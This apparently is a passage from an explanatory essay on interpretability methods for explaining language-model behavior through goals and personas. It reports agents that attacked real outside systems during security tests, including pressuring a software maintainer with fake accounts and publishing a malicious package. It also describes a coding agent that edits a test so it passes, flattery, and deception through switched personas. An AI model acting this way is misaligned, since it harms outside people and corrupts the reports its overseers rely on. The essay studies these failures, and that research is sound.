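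The analyst also needs a rule for pooling the scores. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a method that rephrases a fact several times, adds up each feature's score over all the positions in a prompt, and discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. It then pools the scores with a power mean:

pooled score = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose feature A scores 4 on each of four phrasings, while feature B scores 16 on one and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 4. Under a power mean with p = ½, A gets 4 and B gets 1. With p = 2, A still gets 4 but B gets 8. *Circuit-Diff* uses both, p = ½ to reward features that recur across phrasings and p = 2 to reward features that matter a lot on any one phrasing. An analyst who reported only one of them would be choosing which feature ranks first in the explanation.

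Finally, pooling prompts that the model handles differently would blend their mechanisms, as happened with addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues therefore sort the examples by which connections mattered for each before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed both ways, this largely separated the variants. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than sorting at random. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to the Mary-and-John task. The circuits for single prompts cluster by sentence format, and each cluster's most typical circuit represents it.

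Ameisen and colleagues got a readable global account of one task, addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the prompt-independent connections between features. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feed into features for answers ending in 5. But addition is a special case, because they could run every input and see exactly when each feature was active. In most other areas, they found these connections hard to understand.

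### An example from code

Tokens in code can be grouped into familiar programming categories, such as loops, conditionals and punctuation. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeQ, a tool that first builds a local explanation of each token a model writes. It starts with an empty context and adds back earlier tokens one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the written token's probability, until the model would again predict that token. CodeQ then groups the tokens by category and pools the results over thousands of outputs. For Python code completion, this gives a table of which categories influence which others.

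Khati and colleagues applied it to a small model with 110 million parameters. On one set of prompts, punctuation was part of the explanation an average of about 36,600 times per trial, conditionals about 330 times and loops about 260 times. These are raw counts, and code contains far more punctuation than loops, so they are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model favors surface syntax over logic. Grouping tokens into categories also cut the entropy, a measure of unpredictability, by about half. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the categories capture real structure, because even arbitrary merging never raises entropy and usually lowers it. For example, four equally common tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and sorting them into any two pairs reduces it to 1.

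The categories come largely from the syntax of the programming language, so a second analyst would arrive at a similar list. However, the table leaves out the order of the tokens. It can show that conditionals influence return statements, but not whether the model used the right conditional.

### What cuts across tasks

Some tendencies span many tasks. A flattering model may overpraise an essay, accept a faulty proof and agree with a user's mistaken self-diagnosis. An explanation organized by task would list these separately under marking, mathematics and medicine, and a reader would have no reason to expect flattery in other tasks. Measuring success at each task may also miss the flattery, since a model can correct every comma in an essay and still overpraise it.

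The coding agent that rewrote a test raises a similar difficulty. If its task is to make the failing test pass, repairing the function and changing the expected value both succeed. A researcher who looked for a circuit using only successful runs could mix the two methods and still get high faithfulness. (Finding such a circuit would be hard in any case. Most of the studies above score a single token, while a repair takes many steps, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) lists long tasks as an open challenge for function vectors.)

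The engineer could tighten the standard by requiring that the test file stay unchanged, but the dishonest run would then count as a failure along with every run in which the agent tried to repair the function and got it wrong. Or the engineer could define "making a test pass by editing it" as a separate task and look for its mechanism, but that requires already knowing that the agent might do this. The description "make the test pass" also doesn't predict what the agent will do if the test file is read-only, because that depends on whether the agent is trying to write working code or only to get a passing test.

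## Goals as the unit

A goal is an outcome that a system organizes its actions to bring about. Unlike a rate or a task description, a goal lets the engineer predict what a coding agent will do when the test file is locked. An agent whose goal is to pass the test by any means will probably try another trick, such as making the function return the one value the test checks for, while an agent whose goal is working code will not.

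The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument for explaining a system by its goals. His essay *True Believers* (1981) compares a visitor from Mars, who predicts events by calculating the motion of every particle, with an ordinary person who overhears one end of a phone call. The caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and has been asked to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian could reach the same prediction only through an astronomically long calculation.

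Dennett calls the ordinary person's method the intentional stance. One works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has seen and heard, what it wants, and what a rational agent with those beliefs and wants would do. The method requires no knowledge of the system's parts, and it still works when the system has to reach its goal in a different way. Anyone who knows the caller's goal can predict that the caller will probably drive to another shop if the nearest one is closed, even without having seen this happen before. A handful of goals might therefore replace thousands of entries about behaviors and tasks. They would also cover the cases that worry safety researchers most, in which an agent gets an opportunity it has never had before and there is no past behavior to count.

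People can easily apply the intentional stance too freely. Dennett points out that a lectern could be described as an agent that wants to stay exactly where it is. The description fits, but it predicts nothing that people didn't already expect.

### From conduct back to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technique for inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse version starts with recorded choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them. In a common form, the analyst proposes a reward function, computes the total reward each available action would lead to, and assumes that the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β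 × total). The number β represents the agent's competence, so the agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is high. The analyst then adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The trouble is that many rewards fit. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any conduct at all. More interesting rewards fit too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if one replaces a reward R with

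R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. The function Φ can assign any number to each state, except that the final state gets 0. The discount factor γ reduces a reward for each step of delay.

Suppose a coding agent can edit the test immediately, or can first find the fault and then either repair it or give up. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 10 once the agent has found the fault and 0 otherwise.

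| Step | R | Added term | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test and finish | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Find the fault | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Then repair it and finish | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Or give up and finish | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Under R, finding and repairing the fault is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under R′ it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Editing the test is worth 6 and giving up is worth 0 under both, so repairing the fault is the best option either way. The added term doesn't change these values because the amount it subtracts when the agent leaves a state cancels, after discounting, the amount it added when the agent entered.

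The two rewards seem to describe different characters. One rewards repaired code, while the other rewards finding faults, gives nothing for repairing them and penalizes leaving them behind. Yet agents with these rewards will act the same way in any situation built from these states. If the engineer makes the repair impossible, for example, both agents will edit the test. So this ambiguity makes an entry's wording unreliable, but not its predictions.

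Other rewards agree only on the situations seen so far, and choosing the wrong one leads to wrong predictions in new situations. An agent that has always worked with locked test files and thorough tests will repair functions whether its goal is working code or passing tests, so its record can't show which goal it has. The two goals will produce different behavior once the agent can edit a test file.

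Behavior alone also can't separate what an agent wants from how good it is at getting it. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. In the formula above, an agent picks one option over another 88% of the time if β = 1 and it values that option 2 points more, or if β = 2 and it values that option 1 point more. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that any policy fits many pairs of a goal and a degree of competence, including perfect pursuit of one goal and perfectly backward pursuit of its opposite. It also shows that choosing the simplest pair doesn't single out the right one. The agent that edited the test may have wanted working code and misunderstood what tests are for. Ruling this out requires evidence from outside the episode, such as the agent correctly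 explaining the purpose of tests when asked.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea behind Dennett's lectern into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, captures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it picks at random:

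score = average of [log p(choice, given the goal) − log p(choice, at random)],

with the competence β set to whatever value predicts best. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which serves the goal. If it always picks that option, it scores 1 bit per choice. If it does so 90% of the time, it scores 0.53 bits, and at 50% it scores zero.

A measure like this could become trivial, because any behavior maximizes the goal "do exactly what this system does". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over states of the world and excluding the system's own actions, so a goal such as "the function works" can fail to fit the system's behavior. They tested the measure only in small simulated worlds. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, the score fell as they mixed more random moves into a good policy, as it should. Applying the measure to a language model would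 require a list of the states that matter and a way to compute the value of each action, and nobody has either for open-ended work. The score also depends on which goals the analyst tries. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

### Asking a model what it prefers

A quicker way to study a language model's goals is to ask it which outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving some money or saving a life. They asked about each pair many times, in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome so that a larger gap between two utilities meant the model chose the higher one more reliably.

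A utility function can fit a model's choices only if they are fairly consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences can't be ranked. The researchers found that these cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest ones. The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs, with GPT-4o apparently valuing lives in some countries more than in others. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

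Critics doubt that the method measures values. A question that allows only A or B can't record that a model considers two lives equally valuable, and over many questions a slight bias from the wording could look like an exchange rate between lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' expressed preferences shifted with small changes in how a question was presented. This weakens the claim that a given utility belongs to the model, but it doesn't undermine the trend toward fewer preference cycles.

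A more basic objection is that consistent answers need not guide any actions. A model that had learned to predict how a thoughtful person ranks outcomes would also give coherent answers, even if it didn't pursue those outcomes when given tools and a task. Answers about hypothetical outcomes therefore can't establish that a model has a goal in Dennett's sense, and researchers have to compare them with what the model does.

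### A goal located inside a network

Looking inside a system might settle which goal it has when its behavior fits more than one. The clearest attempt, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), studies a much simpler agent, a network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so "reach the cheese" and "go to the top right" explained the mouse's behavior equally well. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze.

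They then searched the activations about halfway through the network. Each of the 128 channels there is a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, and in 11 of them high values marked the cheese's location. Raising a single number in one of these 11 grids often sent the mouse to the corresponding spot, although there was no cheese there. This worked better for some squares, particularly those near the route to the corner.

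This is stronger evidence than a fitted reward, because the researchers changed the target and the behavior changed with it. But the network held several copies of the target, the edits gave only partial control, and the mouse was still drawn to the corner. Even a mouse in a maze had at least two goals for an explanation to describe, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued. A language model's goals are much harder to locate, since they don't have coordinates. Researchers have, however, trained a hidden objective into a language model to test whether auditors could find it.

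### When agents attacked real systems

In 2026, several companies' agents acted against real outside systems during security tests. To work out why, investigators could use methods that are impossible with a person, such as rewinding an agent to the moment before an attack and changing what it knew.

The best-studied case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and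 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise.

An intentional explanation with a false belief seems to fit perfectly: the model wanted to finish the exercise and thought the maintainer was part of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation in a simulation without internet access. Agents on long jobs periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary Mythos 5 would work from, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements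 to all 16, and separately asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16 statements in place, the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. Five other recent models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would cause harm. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

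Anthropic investigated four other incidents, in which agents were told they had no internet access but an error had connected them to the real internet. In July, it attributed three of these to Claude's mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

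### A goal, a habit or a misjudgment?

If the attacks were a misjudgment, correcting the judgment should stop them. This largely worked for Claude Opus 4.7 when the correction addressed permission. The model had recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. Anthropic replayed the run with different additions. With no addition, the model acted against the company in 69% of replays. A record showing that the business was real made no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. A mistaken belief about permission and a failure to check it explain this pattern well.

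Mythos 5 behaved differently in the incident that Anthropic studied, in which it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Investigators replayed the point where it settled on this plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

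Mythos 5 was also able to read the evidence. When separate copies of the model were shown each result from the run on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said this for 1% of them. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar slant in the AISI case. They cataloged 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did. If the mistakes were due to poor judgment alone, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

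A goal explains much of this behavior. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions to get from its plan to a published package, and it switched methods whenever one failed, like Dennett's driver going from shop to shop. A habit of repeating an action wouldn't produce that. But a goal of getting the flag regardless of the rules doesn't fit either. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the message was the last thing it had read. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns in 40%. Neither a goal that overrode the rules nor one that respected them would explain why the model usually stopped right after reading the message but did so less often a few turns later. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It resembles a habit, except that a whole plan persists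 rather than a single action.

Momentum may also explain why clear evidence seemed to change the model's behavior in one investigation but not the other. In Anthropic's replay, one unambiguous line stating that the system was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. In AISI's replay, 16 statements had no effect. Anthropic's line appeared just as the model was about to commit to its plan, whereas AISI's statements were in a summary of work that already included an attack in progress. The incidents differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

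The most accurate entry for Mythos 5 would therefore combine three claims: it pursues the assigned task, recent activity strengthens its commitment to the current plan, and it interprets evidence in favor of continuing. The third claim is a problem for Dennett's intentional stance, which starts with what a system ought to believe given its evidence. An observer who followed that method would have predicted that the model would stop, but the goal appears to have shaped the model's beliefs.

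Here too, different combinations of goals and competence can explain the same behavior. One can describe Mythos 5 as indifferent to strangers and good at reading evidence, or as concerned about strangers and bad at reading evidence whenever a task is at stake. The replays were meant to hold the model's belief fixed while observing its conduct, but the only measure of the belief was what the model said. Anthropic's tools for reading activations gave weak hints of unspoken doubts, which the company considers inconclusive. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training records.

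### Same goal, different limits

The description "pursues the assigned task" also fits models that behave very differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. All of them were trying to complete the exercise, but they differed in what they would refuse to do for it. Their reasoning showed this even in the runs without an attack. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

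A list of goals therefore needs a list of limits beside it, and users most want to know the limits. The figures also need the caution that applies to any test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, so part of their better record may come from recognizing the test.

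Some behavior is hard to explain with any goal. When Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of real harm and Anthropic's investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. No fixed set of beliefs and wants produces both the concession and its withdrawal. Adding a want for each anomaly, such as a want to appear consistent to the questioner, would soon turn the explanation back into a list of behaviors.

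Language models also take most of their goals from the prompt. The same network will help one user argue for one side of a debate and the next user argue for the other. A global explanation that listed every such goal would be as long as the list of possible prompts. The single entry "does what the prompt asks" would cover almost all of them, but it would omit how the model treats other people who stand in the way of a user's goal. What stays the same across prompts looks more like a temperament than a goal, and researchers disagree about whether it belongs to the network or only to the character it is enacting.

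## Personas as the unit

A persona is a recognizable character with stable traits that a model can enact. A global explanation organized by persona would have an entry for the Assistant, the default character that developers train a chat model to enact, and one for every other character the model tends to slip into. To predict what a coding agent will do with a locked test file, an engineer would ask which character it is enacting. An agent enacting a conscientious programmer would admit that it was stuck, while one enacting a corner-cutter would look for another workaround.

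Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the fullest case for this unit in *The Persona Selection Model*. They don't claim the idea as their own, but they state it more exactly than earlier writers did. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it by or about people. Suppose a story has Linda asking David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the network has to model what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training therefore teaches the network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots. Post-training adjusts the network to answer users as its developers prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines the network's model of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine the system's behavior.

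### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as changing the probabilities of the many implicit hypotheses that a pre-trained network has about who the Assistant is. Each training example raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given the example's answer, and lowers the probability of the others.

Here is a case with invented numbers. The network gives a 95% probability to a diligent Assistant and 5% to a corner-cutting one. Training then rewards an episode in which the Assistant edits a test to make it pass, which a diligent programmer would do 1% of the time and a corner-cutter 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the corner-cutter becomes

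(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.68.

The model should now also cut corners in spreadsheets and essays, although the training episode involved neither. If the user had asked for the edit, both characters would have made it, and the probability would have stayed at 5%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general.

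Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the conversation also counts as evidence about which one the model is playing. If a prompt contains dozens of examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to comply with the next one. The same reasoning might explain, though this is speculation, why Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to resume an attack after a few turns of its own activity. By then, its transcript was a long record of a character that keeps going.

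Some evidence for the theory comes from odd things that models write. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave making paperclips as the goal. That is a stock goal of dangerous AIs in stories, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, without having seen an example of this.

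All of these results came before the theory's 2026 statement. Under the forum version of *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are badly taught, not malicious, so a model that learned to write such code and stayed friendly would also have seemed to fit. The reply was that only the change matters. A malicious programmer is more likely than a well-meaning one to insert security holes that nobody requested, so training on such code should make malice more common than before, even if it remains rare. This answers the objection about the direction of the effect, but the theory can't be used to predict whether one bad episode matters a little or a lot, because nobody knows the real counterparts of the 95% and 1% above.

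### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a character trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to networks that have only been pre-trained.

To find a vector for "evil", the researchers prompt the model to play either an evil character or a harmless one, and have it answer the same 20 questions as each. One question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet, and the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. They phrase each instruction five ways. An LLM judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the answers that fail. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts a vector for altruism,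 keeps a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 and its opposite scores below 50.

The researchers next average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each remaining answer. They then subtract the harmless average from the evil one, much as the simpler variant of TCAV does for stripes. Suppose that, in a layer with two activations, this gives the persona vector (3, −4). To check that this direction affects behavior, they steer the model with it:

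new activation = old activation + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ is its length (5 in the example), μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength of the steering. With μ = 10 and c = 0.2, steering adds 2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, −1.6) to the activation. The judge then scores answers to 20 new questions with and without steering. If steering makes the answers more evil, the direction can cause the trait rather than merely accompany it.

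Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method to saved snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B to find out when the vectors form. Vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could already steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, but two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be close to 0. This supports the claim that post-training draws on characters the network already has. But the study covered only four traits, and one of them, humor, had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

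The name "persona vector" also overstates what the vector captures. Evil, for example, is a trait that many different characters share. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no precise definition of a persona and uses the word interchangeably with traits and roles. They also found that different ways of eliciting a trait bring out different facets of it, so two analysts could extract different vectors for "evil". A character presumably combines many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) takes a step toward representing such combinations by extracting vectors for 53 traits and steering with two at a time.

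### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead. With Claude's help, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge sorted the responses by whether the model fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers dropped the last group and averaged the activations within each of the other two, so one role could yield two vectors. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

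They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Relatively few components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors: 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama.

The first component had fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other. The default Assistant was near the professional extreme on this component, but somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. The table shows how similar the roles' positions on each component are across models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

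| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

The first component is therefore a good candidate for something many models share. The third is not, because it seems to separate solitary roles from sociable ones in Gemma but runs from passionate to robotic in Llama. Principal component analysis can only describe differences among the roles the researchers chose, so a list that includes both leviathans and accountants is likely to produce a component that separates them. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits and again found Assistant-like ones, such as calm and methodical, at one end of the first component, so the choice of roles is less likely to be the only cause of this pattern.

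The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience, and with more steering it prayed to the god of the code. Steering toward the Assistant made the models less likely to adopt other personas. Prompts that assigned the models a harmful persona got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to the persona prompts.

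The axis also affects networks that have had no post-training. The researchers took it from chat models, added it to the pre-trained versions of Gemma and a related Llama model, and prompted them to complete sentences beginning "My job is to". The completions shifted toward therapists and consultants and away from religious callings. Much of the Assistant seems to come from helpful humans in the training text, as the persona selection model would predict.

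### Drifting out of character

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the Assistant persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and when users pressed them about their own consciousness.

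A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the message just before it, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Practical questions could also bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen started out playing a broker of illegal information and complied with every request. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it was back in the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

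The researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant makes a model more likely to give harmful answers by assigning it a role in the first turn of a conversation and asking a harmful question in the second. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation across roles and opening questions. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis therefore shows that the model has left its usual character, but not which character has replaced it.

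It is still useful for keeping the model in place. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes an activation h only if it falls too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The vector v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation is at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the activation to 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded, roughly where the Assistant normally is. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

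Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers used these same tests to choose the settings, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. They also replayed whole conversations. In one, a user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it answered cautiously. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the agents people use now.

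*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the earlier finding that coding keeps models in character. The researchers collected 57 long sessions of real work with AI agents, most of it programming. They copied each session at various points and asked the model in each copy a personal question, such as what its favorite programming language is. After a session of 9,643 steps, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might answer "Python". An LLM judge scored how Assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after real work than after meaningless filler of the same length.

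The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured activations in short simulated conversations, while Ding and colleagues measured the wording of answers after far longer ones. The change in wording also appeared early in a session and didn't build up steadily. Sessions in shuffled order, or from unrelated work, had a similar effect, and inserting a single exchange usually restored the original manner. A model that names a favorite language may have become more casual without becoming a different character, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that any underlying persona has changed.

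A model may also leave the Assistant persona easily because nobody fully defined it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes the blogger nostalgebraist's argument that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character. The network has to fill the gaps with whatever its training text and post-training examples suggest, and these describe many different assistants.

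### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues ask whether the system could still surprise an engineer who completely understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals. They describe a range of possible answers.

One view is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction. It holds that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off in an unusual situation. The opposite view, the "operating system", treats the network as a neutral simulation engine that, like the laws of physics, has no goals, so every goal in the system belongs to a character. Several views fall in between. For example, the network might simulate an actor who plays the Assistant and sometimes distorts the part, or a story in which a helpful Assistant is due to turn bad.

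Another intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character answers. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob when asked about them. If it switches, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying. A global explanation could describe both characters perfectly and still miss the deception, and a probe trained on lying characters might miss it too.

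The available evidence counts against the extreme positions but doesn't settle the matter. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as though the request were part of a data file. A shoggoth with steady goals should presumably show some sign of them outside chats, but in most cases none appears.

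In another test, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the user's next word, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favored the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the network it was built from typically gave each outcome about 50%. We would not expect a neutral simulator to favor the Assistant's preferred outcome. But defenders of the operating system view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, and defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself now has preferences. Marks and colleagues consider the question open.

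They also discuss behavior that no human character would show. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was true, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was true. Strings of apparent nonsense can get models to comply with harmful requests.

Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the network simulating the character, not to the character itself. A character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. They suggest that the self-contradiction may arise because the network models the Assistant both as good at arithmetic and as inclined to answer "no" to what look like trick questions, and that the nonsense strings disrupt the simulation. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory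 harder to refute, because its defenders can blame any inhuman behavior on poor simulation. Ruling that out would require separate evidence of what the network can do.

The evidence from inside models may be biased as well. Marks and colleagues point out that post-trained networks mostly reuse features from pre-training, and cite a study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. They add that the reused features may be easier to interpret than the new ones. If so, researchers would mostly find human-like characters even if something unfamiliar also affected behavior. Post-training has been growing, which gives a network more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues write that the theory did not seem to become less accurate during 2025, but that it might in the future.

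### What a persona belongs to

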